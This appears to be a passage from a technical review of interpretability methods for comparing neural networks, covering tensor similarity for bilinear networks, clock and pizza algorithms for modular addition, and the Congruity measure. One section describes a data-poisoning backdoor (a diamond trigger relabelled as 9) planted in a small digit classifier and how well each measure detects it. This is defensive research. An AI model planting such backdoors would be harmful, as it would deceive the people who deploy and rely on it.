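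$$f_i(x) = \sum_{j,k} A_{ijk}\, x_j x_k, \qquad A_{ijk} = \sum_h D_{ih} L_{hj} R_{hk}$$

The array A is the layer's weight tensor, which has three indices instead of a matrix's two. Reordering the hidden neurons doesn't change A, because it only changes the order of the terms in the sum over h. Doubling a row of L and halving the matching column of D also leaves A the same, because the factors cancel.

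One ambiguity remains. Since x₁x₂ = x₂x₁, a layer can store the coefficient of this product under (1, 2), under (2, 1), or as a mixture of both. Symmetrisation removes the ambiguity by averaging the two entries:

$$A^{\text{sym}}_{ijk} = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_{ijk} + A_{ikj})$$

Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal, because a polynomial's values determine its coefficients. The same holds for polynomials of higher degree, where symmetrisation averages the tensor over all orderings of the inputs.

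The tensor is also useful for finding parts. For any one output, the symmetrised tensor is an ordinary symmetric matrix, and its eigenvectors rewrite the output as a weighted sum of squares. For example,

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, did this for small classifiers of handwritten digits. The leading eigenvectors looked like pen strokes or whole digits, and their cosine similarity across training runs was between 0.8 and 0.9. They also tested a classifier on a puzzle with a known answer, where the correct output was "true" if an image resembled either a hidden target or the target's negative. One eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and its eigenvector measured exactly that resemblance.

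### Tensor similarity

The measure that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues proposed in May 2026 is the cosine similarity of the symmetrised tensors:

$$\text{sim}(f, g) = \frac{\langle A^{\text{sym}}, B^{\text{sym}} \rangle}{\|A^{\text{sym}}\|\,\|B^{\text{sym}}\|}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The score is 1 if and only if f = λg on all inputs for some positive λ. This is because a cosine similarity of 1 means that one tensor is a positive multiple of the other (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and symmetrised tensors correspond one-to-one with functions.

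To see how this works, take two layers that both compute x₁x₂, with one hidden neuron each and no bias terms. The first has L = (1, 0) and R = (0, 1), and the second has them the other way round. Listed together, their left and right weights are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0. The weight tensors also look different, but symmetrisation turns both into the same matrix:

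$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\ \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

So the tensor similarity is 1.

For a layer that computes x₁² and another that computes x₂², the two tensors have no nonzero entries in common, and the score is 0. This is a reasonable answer if we care about coefficients. But the outputs of these layers do have something in common, since neither is ever negative. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore introduce a second version, the Gaussian metric, which corresponds to comparing outputs:

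$$\text{sim}_G(f, g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x) \cdot g(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|f(x)\|^2}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|g(x)\|^2}}$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over inputs whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This is the output score from the start of the section, but with infinitely many random inputs instead of a test set. We can calculate it without running either layer. For single-output layers without bias terms,

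$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\, g(x)] = 2\,\langle A^{\text{sym}}, B^{\text{sym}} \rangle + \text{tr}(A^{\text{sym}})\,\text{tr}(B^{\text{sym}})$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For x₁² and x₂² this gives 2·0 + 1·1 = 1. Each function paired with itself gives 2·1 + 1·1 = 3, so the score is 1/√(3·3) = 1/3. The two layers that compute x₁x₂ still score 1.

The guarantee holds for both versions, but their scores can differ widely below 1. Suppose f sums the squares of inputs 1 to 50, and g sums the squares of inputs 51 to 100. They share no inputs, and their plain score is 0. Their Gaussian score is 2500/2600, or about 0.96, because both outputs usually stay fairly close to 50. A Gaussian score of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that two parts do nearly the same thing.

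### Deeper networks

Stacking bilinear layers gives polynomials of higher degree, up to 2ⁿ for n layers. With four layers and 100 inputs, the full tensor would need 100¹⁶, or 10³², entries for each output, which is more than any computer could store. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore use a method from *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) that goes through the two networks one layer at a time.

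The method keeps a table G. The entry in row a and column b is the inner product between value a in the first network and value b in the second. At the input, G is the identity matrix, because both networks receive the same inputs. At each layer we update it:

$$E = (L_A G L_B^\top) \odot (R_A G R_B^\top) + (L_A G R_B^\top) \odot (R_A G L_B^\top)$$

$$G_{\text{new}} = D_A\, E\, D_B^\top$$

The first term in E compares left weights with left weights and right with right. The second compares left with right, which accounts for the symmetrisation. After the last layer, the diagonal entries of G add up to the inner product of the two networks. We then compute the same sum for each network paired with itself and divide as before, which cancels any constant factor.

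For the two layers that compute x₁x₂, left-with-left and right-with-right are both 0, while left-with-right and right-with-left are both 1. This gives G = 0·0 + 1·1 = 1. Each layer paired with itself also gives 1, so the score is again 1.

This saves a huge amount of memory but weakens the guarantee, because the recursion symmetrises within each layer and not across layers. Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ in its first layer and squares it in the second, while another computes x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiplies them in the second. Both output x₁²x₂² on every input. But the inner products of x₁x₂ with x₁² and x₂² are both 0, so G is zero after the first layer and the final score is 0.

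For networks with several layers, a score of 1 still shows that the functions match up to a positive factor, but a low score doesn't show that they differ. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that symmetrising across all the layers would be intractable. In their post, they call the recursion "a very tight approximation". That may be true of the networks they trained, but the example above shows that it isn't true in general. Their steps for bilinear layers also leave out the trace term, so they give 0 instead of 1/3 for x₁² and x₂², as the plain version does.

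### Four experiments

The experiments mostly compare checkpoints from a single network's training. The first used SVHN, a collection of digits from photographs of house numbers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a model with one bilinear layer on the digits 0 to 4, then added one digit at a time until it was training on all ten. As a control, they kept training it on the same data. They then removed the 9s to make the model forget them, and finally put them back.

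Tensor similarity separated the checkpoints trained with 9s from those trained without them. CKA on the outputs and cosine similarity of the weights showed much weaker patterns. We can also compare a single slice of the tensor, meaning the entries that feed one output. In the slice for 9, the checkpoints from after 9s were removed from the data resembled those from before the model had trained on any 9s, and were orthogonal to those trained with 9s. The slices for the other digits changed far less. This is good evidence that tensor similarity can locate a change, at least in a network this small.

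In the second experiment, one bilinear layer learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. Its accuracy on the training data rose immediately, and its accuracy on held-out data jumped to 100% much later. Tensor similarity showed that the network kept changing after that jump, until the frequencies it uses to represent the numbers settled near the end of training. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this change, although the loss was also still falling.

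The backdoor experiment is the most relevant to safety. During further training on SVHN, 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the upper right corner and the label 9. The model learned to classify 96% of attacked images as 9, while its accuracy on clean images was 85% in training and 81% in testing. For each measure, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues calculated a shift, which is the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the attack minus that between checkpoints on opposite sides. A larger shift means the measure separates the two groups more clearly.

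| Measure | Shift |
| --- | --- |
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, slice for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Outputs on attacked images gave the clearest signal, but a defender would have to know the trigger to use them. Tensor similarity did better than the other two measures that don't require the trigger, but only modestly better than the cosine similarity of the weights. Computing the figure of 0.43 also requires knowing which digit the attacker chose. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say that picking this slice in advance "would be cheating". They suggest tracing the change back to the responsible parameters instead, and say that this would point mostly to 9, though the attack also affected 4.

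To use this as a backdoor detector, a defender also needs a clean version of the model for comparison and an estimate of how large a shift to expect from harmless fine-tuning, which changes a model's function too. The defender can conclude from a shift of 0.24 alone that the function changed, but not that someone attacked the model.

The last experiment used a language model with two layers of bilinear attention, no MLP blocks, and 2.9 million parameters. Bilinear attention multiplies two attention patterns together entry by entry and omits the softmax so that the model is a polynomial. Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity showed several periods of training with sharp transitions between them. The other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, even though how well the model had learned common short sequences of tokens kept changing for most of training.

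Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues didn't investigate what changed at these transitions. In the digit experiment, they knew in advance when the model should gain or lose a digit. Here they didn't know when to expect changes, so the sharper pattern might reflect changes that matter for text or changes that show up only on inputs the model never receives.

### Problems with the interpretation of the score

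Tensor similarity depends only on the functions that two parts compute, not on how they compute them. For example, one layer can compute x₁x₂ with one hidden neuron, and another can compute it with two, as (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4. Their tensor similarity is 1. On the input (2, 3), both output 6, which the second layer computes as 6.25 − 0.25. Ablating the first layer's only neuron reduces the output to 0, but ablating one neuron in the second layer leaves the other's contribution, which is either −0.25 or 6.25.

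Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues want the score to behave this way, since one of their criteria for a good measure is that it shouldn't matter whether a mechanism sits in one neuron or is spread over many neurons or several layers. That makes sense if we want to know whether fine-tuning changed a model's function. To learn about the steps of the computation, we could compare the networks one layer at a time, but then changes of basis between layers matter again, because they cancel only when we multiply the whole network out.

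Another problem is that the Gaussian version of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' measure, which they call independent of data, assumes an input distribution that is nothing like images or text. Suppose f = x₁² and g = x₁² + x₂², and x₂ is 0 in all real data. The two functions agree on every real input, but their Gaussian score is only 0.82.

They tested how much this matters by training small bilinear networks to find the position of the second-largest of four numbers, with numbers drawn from nine different distributions. For eight of the nine, the correlation between tensor similarity and output similarity was above 0.9. For the ninth, in which the last number was always −10, it was 0.61. The last position was never the correct answer there, so many of the networks' weights had no effect on their answers to those inputs but still affected the tensor.

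This is encouraging, but the test was easy, with only one layer and four inputs. Most of the networks also did the task badly, because a bilinear layer without bias terms gives the same output for x and −x. On distributions symmetric around zero, they got only about half of the answers right. Language models seem more likely to resemble the exception, since nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense that the model never has to handle.

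A commenter on the post raised this concern, noting that much of the measured difference between two language models could come from their behavior on random strings. One of the researchers replied that showing such differences "is actually a feature (not a bug) for me" and that the general definition allows other metrics, such as one based on the covariance of a chosen dataset.

Both replies are reasonable, but they conflict. If we use a metric based on real data in the example above, f and g score 1, which is what we want if x₂ never matters. But if x₂ is a backdoor's trigger, the metric misses the backdoor, as a clean test set would, because the data doesn't contain the trigger. A researcher therefore has to decide which unusual inputs matter before choosing the metric.

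### How well bilinear transformers perform

The largest practical limit is that all of this requires a polynomial network. Most current language models are not polynomial, because they use softmax attention and MLP blocks with nonlinearities such as SwiGLU, a bilinear layer with a nonlinear function applied to one of its two factors. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes how to write an ordinary transformer as a tensor, but that tensor depends on the input. Comparing two such tensors therefore covers only one input at a time, which removes most of the advantage over comparing outputs.

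Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that the trade-off is fundamental, and that no measure for ordinary networks seems to be independent of data, unaffected by symmetries and efficient to compute all at once. If so, the value of tensor similarity depends on whether anyone would want to use a bilinear network.

There is fairly good evidence that bilinear MLP blocks perform about as well as ordinary ones. In 2020, Noam Shazeer found that they did better than ReLU blocks in language models and almost as well as SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear transformers reached the same loss as ordinary ones for the same training time, but a slightly higher loss for the same amount of data. Dooms and colleagues put the extra data needed at 6%. In their tests on SVHN, stacks of one to four bilinear layers were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth,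 although their abstract describes the accuracy as equal.

Replacing softmax attention is less well tested. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained four language models with about 500 million parameters each, using different combinations of MLP block and attention. The fully bilinear version needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Swapping the MLP blocks made almost no difference, so nearly all of the extra data was needed because of the change in attention.

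Bilinear attention had an advantage in this comparison because it had more parameters, but the training setup had been tuned for softmax attention. Riggs also treated each training step as taking equal time, although softmax attention ran much faster with existing code. Taking such things into account, Riggs guesses that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better. In models the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear versions did much worse. The models also normalise their queries and keys in a way that isn't polynomial, so tensor similarity wouldn't apply exactly to them.

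All of these results except Shazeer's come from people who develop or promote bilinear networks. A model with 500 million parameters is also small by current standards. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that even if bilinear models never become competitive, they are useful for testing ideas about interpretability, because researchers can analyse them exactly.

Someone who already has an ordinary model could try converting it to use bilinear MLP blocks. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) reports that this can be done by fine-tuning TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. But the converted model may not perform the same computation as the original, and tensor similarity can't compare the two because the original isn't a polynomial. A researcher would have to compare their outputs, derivatives and responses to interventions, as with a transcoder.

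## Comparing the algorithms of separately trained networks

Researchers have mostly used modular addition to argue about whether separately trained networks learn the same algorithm. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Small networks learn it perfectly, and there are few enough inputs to test every one, so any disagreement has to be about the steps the networks use to compute the answer.

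### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with p = 113 and worked out how it adds. The network places the numbers around a circle, so that adding becomes rotating. It does this at several frequencies. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/p. The steps are:

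1. Represent a and b by the cosines and sines of their angles.
2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. If the two angles are u and v, the formulas are

$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v$$

$$\sin(u+v) = \sin u \cos v + \cos u \sin v$$

3. For each possible answer c, compute cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.
4. Add up the results for all the frequencies to get the logit of c.

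For example, suppose p = 12, as on a clock face, and the network adds 10 and 3. At frequency 1, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.87 and 1. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which is the angle 30°, or 1 o'clock. In step 3, the right answer, 1, scores 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, so the margin is small. At frequency 5, the right answer also scores 1, but its neighbours score −0.87. When the scores from both frequencies are added, the right answer scores 2, its neighbours score 0, and the highest-scoring wrong answers (3 and 11) score 1.

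With p = 113, the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores 0.998, so a network needs several frequencies to separate the correct answer clearly from the wrong ones. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

Several results indicated that the network used this algorithm. The weights that turn the MLP neurons into logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, the formulas in step 2 explained over 90% of the variance in the neurons' activations. A weighted sum of the five cosines from step 3 explained 95% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the real logits with this sum lowered the loss. Ablating the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while ablating all the others slightly improved performance.

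### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the clock and argued that very similar networks often learn a different one. They trained transformers with p = 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, which gives both numbers the same weight whatever they are. Adding the angles in step 2 requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Ordinary attention, unlike constant attention, can do this because its weights depend on the input and multiply other quantities that also depend on it.

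The networks with constant attention instead seemed to average the two points on the circle. In the example above, the points for 10 and 3 are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1), and their midpoint is (0.25, 0.07). It lies at 15°, half the angle of the right answer. The network now has to double the angle, which it can do approximately with absolute values. If the midpoint is (x, y), it computes

$$\alpha = |x| - |y|, \qquad \beta = \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

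This gives (0.18, 0.09), at an angle of about 27°, and the nearest number on the clock face is 1. Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the pizza because the midpoints lie inside the circle, and each answer owns a pair of opposite slices. (The circuits they found in trained networks were more complicated than this two-term version.)

The logits of the two algorithms differ by one factor:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

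The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, although both sums equal 1. It is 0 for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, so this frequency alone can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. The network needs other frequencies, at which those numbers aren't opposite each other.

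Zhong and colleagues used three measurements to separate the algorithms.

**Gradient symmetricity** is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the two input numbers' embeddings. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the same small change to either one has the same effect, and the score should be 1. The network with constant attention scored 0.99, and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.33.

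**Distance irrelevance** measures how little the right answer's logit depends on a − b. It is the standard deviation of that logit among pairs (a, b) with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. An ideal pizza scores 0. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the other 0.85. An ideal clock has no score, because that logit never varies and the formula gives 0/0. A real network's high score therefore reflects only variation that an ideal clock wouldn't have.

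The third measurement is how well each formula fits the logits. Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to a single circle and found that the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's logits, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

Explained variance can be weak evidence, since even the wrong formula can reach 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that on artificial logits from an ideal clock and an ideal pizza, each formula explains 81% of the variance in the other's logits. We can derive the clock formula's share of a pizza's variance by dividing the squared average of |cos| by the average of cos², which gives (2/π)²/(1/2), or about 0.81. Someone who fitted only the clock formula to a pizza network might well mistake it for a clock. Nanda and colleagues' 95% is well above 81%. A better test is to fit the clock formula first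 and then measure how much more of the variance the pizza formula explains. The increase is 0.19 for an ideal pizza, and it was at most 0.0012 for the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered*.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and in wider networks the change came at a higher share. Some networks may be hybrids, with a clock at one frequency and a pizza at another. These results cover only networks whose embeddings form circles, and only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task passed the test for circular embeddings. Some of the others had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

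### The case for a single algorithm

*Zoom In* had proposed that similar circuits form in different networks, and the clock and pizza algorithms looked like a counterexample in one of the simplest tasks. Two papers by overlapping groups at McGill University and elsewhere argue that they are not a counterexample, and the second paper makes the stronger claim.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) compares the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. To add 10 and 9 on a 12-hour clock, we can use the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4. Dividing by 3 leaves remainders of 1 and 0, which add to 1, so the answer is 1, 4, 7 or 10. Dividing by 4 leaves 2 and 1, which add to 3, so the answer is 3, 7 or 11. The answer is therefore 7, the only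 number on both lists.

This doesn't work for a prime such as 59, which has no smaller factors. But a neuron with a single frequency still responds to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is in that group. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency produces different groups, and the answer is the number that these groups have in common.

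They also prove how many frequencies this takes. If the frequencies are random and each adds a cosine to the logits, then with m frequencies the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For p = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough, and nine are enough when p is a hundred times larger. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of p in clocks, pizzas and ordinary MLPs, as the theorem suggests. Replacing first-layer neurons with fitted sine waves preserved the networks' accuracy.

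McCracken and colleagues accept that clocks and pizzas differ in detail, but compare them to two implementations of breadth-first search, a method for exploring a graph. If one implementation uses a queue and the other a linked list, the compiled programs differ but still run the same algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the details match too. They start from the observation that the input to a first-layer neuron is approximately

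$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R)$$

where θ_a and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers at the neuron's frequency, and φ_L and φ_R are fixed shifts called phases. If the two phases are equal, this is the same as

$$2\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_a + \theta_b}{2} + \phi\right)$$

The first factor is the same for every neuron at that frequency, so it appears in the logits as the pizza algorithm's extra factor. If the phases are instead independent, the first factor becomes cos((θ_a − θ_b + φ_L − φ_R)/2), which differs between neurons and averages out when there are many of them. The logits then have the clock algorithm's form, even though no neuron received the summed angle as input.

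*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network of the second kind works. If its ReLU neurons have independent random phases and matching output weights, the probability that it adds correctly approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. So in Zhong and colleagues' measurements, logits with the clock's form don't show that the network used the clock's second step. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), neurons with one frequency each do emerge in two-layer networks, and the random starting weights determine which frequencies they get.

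Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that when the phases are equal, the neurons' inputs lie on a two-dimensional disc, the shape associated with the pizza algorithm, and that when the phases are independent, the inputs lie on a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions. In a true clock, the inputs would lie on the edge of a circle. They then examined a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, the points formed a disc, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance at the frequency they examined. Only an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, produced a torus. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

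This is good evidence against the claim that attention adds the angles before they reach the MLP. It is weaker evidence that the networks run the same algorithm, because it only compares activations on ordinary inputs. Zhong and colleagues' gradients measure the effect of slightly changing an embedding, and that effect clearly differs between the two kinds of network.

The answer therefore depends on what we compare:

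| What we compare | Clock and pizza networks |
| --- | --- |
| Answers to every sum | Same |
| "Use several frequencies to narrow down the answer" | Same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Shape of the first-layer neurons' inputs | Same in the networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared |
| Whether the right answer's logit depends on a − b | Different: distance irrelevance of 0.85 and 0.17 |
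| Response to small changes in either embedding | Different: gradient symmetricity of 0.33 and 0.99 |

The description in the second row is substantive because it excludes a lookup table and makes a prediction about the number of frequencies. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings are an exception. They learn every available frequency, about p/2 of them, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why adding a layer or trainable embeddings changes this. The second row seems to be the right level for predicting how a network scales with p, but editing the attention weights requires the description in the last row.

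### Comparing circuits inside one model

The same problem arises in language models, where there is no formula to fit. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) compares the circuits that Gemma 2 2B uses for different kinds of addition problem. Sun sorted the problems into 64 kinds by the number of digits in each number, measured how much each connection in the model mattered for each kind, and checked whether the connections ranked in a similar order from one kind to another.

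Whether the model has one addition circuit or many depends on how similar the rankings have to be. With a required correlation of 0.4, all 64 kinds of problem belonged to one family. At 0.6 there were roughly five families, and near 1 each kind had its own. Each family linked similar pairs in chains, so two kinds could share a family without being similar to each other. The differences between families still had some meaning, since problems with the longer number first fell into different families from those with the longer number second, and the model's accuracy on the two orders sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points.

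This method needs the same list of connections on both sides, so it can't compare two networks with different architectures.

### Interpretive equivalence

Sun and Toneva propose a way to compare separately trained networks without describing either one's algorithm. In their terms, an interpretation is a description of an algorithm at a chosen level of detail, and its implementations are the networks it correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

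To allow for degrees, they measure the distance between the two sets of implementations:

$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1, A_2) = d_H\big(\text{implementations of } A_1,\ \text{implementations of } A_2\big)$$

Here d_H is the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. For example, the distance between {0, 1} and {0, 5} is 4, because 5 is 4 away from its nearest counterpart, 1.

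Sun and Toneva fix the level of detail in advance. They prove that otherwise all networks with the same outputs would count as equivalent, even if one used the clock algorithm and another used the pizza algorithm.

### The Congruity procedure

Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva use a sampling procedure called Congruity. Their conference slides give the intuition: if two models use the same interpretation, suitable perturbations of one can make it look like the other. For networks 1 and 2, the procedure is:

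1. Find the components of each network that don't matter for the task.
2. Make variants of each network by changing or ablating those components. The behaviour should stay the same, so each variant counts as another implementation of the same interpretation.
3. Draw two variants of network 1 and two of network 2.
4. Check whether the first variant of network 1 is at least as close to its sibling as to the first variant of network 2. If so, add 1 to a running total s.
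5. Do the same starting from network 2.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 n times, and calculate

$$\text{Congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

"Close" means that a linear map can turn one variant's activations into the other's with little error, in both directions.

If the two networks' variants come from the same distribution, a sibling and a stranger are equally likely to be closer. Each comparison then adds 1 about half the time, and each round has two comparisons, so s/n and Congruity are both about 1. If the networks are clearly different, the sibling is always closer, so s/n is 2 and Congruity is 0. With 100 rounds, a total of 104 gives a Congruity of 0.96, and a total of 198 gives 0.02.

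The formula can give a misleading result, because s/n is also 1 when one network's variants are always closer to their siblings than to the other network's variants, and the other network's variants never are. Suppose the variants of network 1 are almost identical, while those of network 2 lie at a distance of 10 from them in random directions. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so network 2's variants are about 14 from one another. All the variants are then closer to network 1's variants than to network 2's, and Congruity is 1 even though the two sets have no member in common. Reporting the two halves of s separately would reveal this.

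### A test with known algorithms

Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, such as testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One of these replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any two counts are equal.

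They compiled each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 variants to follow the same steps. The variants had 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 attention heads per layer, and embeddings of 32 to 2,048 dimensions. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. This is a fairly demanding test because networks with the same algorithm could have very different architectures. An intermediate score between sorting algorithms is plausible, since they share their first step and differ afterwards, but the experiment does not show that 0.43 is the right score.

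### GPT-2 and Pythia

The next test used indirect object identification in two families of language models, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier studies of individual circuits had found that GPT-2 small and medium solve the task the same way, and that the Pythia models share a different circuit. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuit with the outputs those heads give on a prompt with the names swapped. They compared activations on 200 sentences.

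Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, as the earlier studies would suggest. Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium scored higher than expected for models from different families, as did Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but suggest that the heads that copy the right name may be subtly similar.

The models in each family also share their training data and most of their design, so a measure that detected only those similarities would have produced much the same pattern. We would need models from one family that use different algorithms, or models from different families that use the same algorithm, to separate the two explanations.

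The high scores within families are also a little surprising. Variants of one model share all the weights that matter for the task, so we might expect them to be closer to each other than to any separately trained model, which would push Congruity towards 0. Perhaps the replaced heads add enough variation to prevent this. But the blind spot described above could also produce high scores when variants differ from each other more at one model size than at another.

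Sun and Toneva conclude from this experiment that, since Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-160M are equivalent on this task, interpreting the smaller one is enough. This would save a great deal of work if it held for tasks that nobody has analysed yet.

### Parts of speech

The last experiment compared how GPT-2 performs two tasks. One was labeling words with their part of speech, given a few examples such as "tree:noun, run:verb". The other was ordinary next-token prediction on 100 sentences from the web. Sun and Toneva expected the two to be most alike for tokens that depend mainly on grammar.

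Congruity with the labelling task averaged 0.48 over all tokens. Articles and prepositions did not differ from this average. Full stops, question marks and exclamation marks scored significantly higher, as did closing brackets and quotation marks, with a medium effect size for both groups. The increase was small for punctuation in general and for opening brackets.

This fits the prediction, but Sun and Toneva chose the groups by intuition, and one can tell a plausible story about most kinds of token. The baseline is a bigger problem. The score between labelling parts of speech and predicting arbitrary web text was 0.48, higher than the 0.43 between two algorithms that both begin by sorting. Scores from different experiments therefore can't be compared directly, and a score means little without a control from the same experiment.

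### The bounds

Sun and Toneva also prove results that connect the distance between interpretations to the distance between activations. The quantities involved are:

- d_repr, the error of the best linear map between the two networks' activations, in whichever direction is worse. The map may not stretch anything.
- κ₁ and κ₂, the largest distance between two implementations of each interpretation. They call this interpretive compression.
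- δ₁ and δ₂, the error when a linear map predicts the network's output from any one layer, or that layer from the output.
- Δ, the largest difference between the two networks' outputs on the task.
- ω, how much of the circuit's measured behaviour the activations fail to capture.
- Lip(ρ₁), the most that a small change in network 1's circuit can be magnified in its activations.

The upper bound is

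$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1, A_2) \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + 2\omega + d_{\text{repr}} + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$$

In words, two interpretations are close if the networks' activations are similar, provided that neither interpretation has widely differing implementations and the error terms are small. The lower bound applies to interpretations within a distance ε of each other:

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{d_{\text{repr}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{\text{Lip}(\rho_1) + 1}$$

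In words, if the activations differ by more than the error terms can explain, the interpretations must differ too.

The proofs assume that Lip(ρ₁), Δ and ω are finite. They also assume that the distance between two implementations depends only on a fixed summary of their circuits, and that the activations determine this summary up to ω. The upper bound also assumes that the first network's architecture supports at least one implementation of the second interpretation whose activations predict the output about as well as the first network's do.

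The lower bound on ε is never positive, so any distance satisfies it. A lemma in the same paper shows that d_repr cannot exceed δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. For example, if δ₁ and δ₂ are both 0.1 and Δ is 0.05, d_repr is at most 0.25, so the numerator of the bound is at most 0. This happens because a small δ makes every layer nearly a linear copy of the output, so two networks with similar outputs have similar activations whatever their algorithms.

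The upper bound is informative only when κ₁ and κ₂ are small. If the implementations of each interpretation can be up to 3 apart, the bound is at least 6 even when the activations match perfectly.

A third result concerns Congruity itself. It gives a lower limit on p, the probability that a sibling is closer than a stranger:

$$p \ge 1 - P\big[d_{\text{repr}}(\text{siblings}) > \kappa_1 + \varepsilon\big] - P\big[d_{\text{repr}}(\text{strangers}) < d_{\text{interp}} - \varepsilon\big]$$

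Sun and Toneva state this for any positive ε, but it fails when ε is large enough. Both probabilities are then 0, so p would be 1 even for a network compared with itself, where it should be one half. The argument works if we also require κ₁ + ε to be less than d_interp − ε. The conclusion is then that Congruity separates two interpretations when the gap between them is larger than the spread within the first. This condition is sensible, but checking it requires d_interp, which the procedure is meant to estimate, so the support for Congruity comes mainly from the experiments.

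### How much the result depends on the set-up

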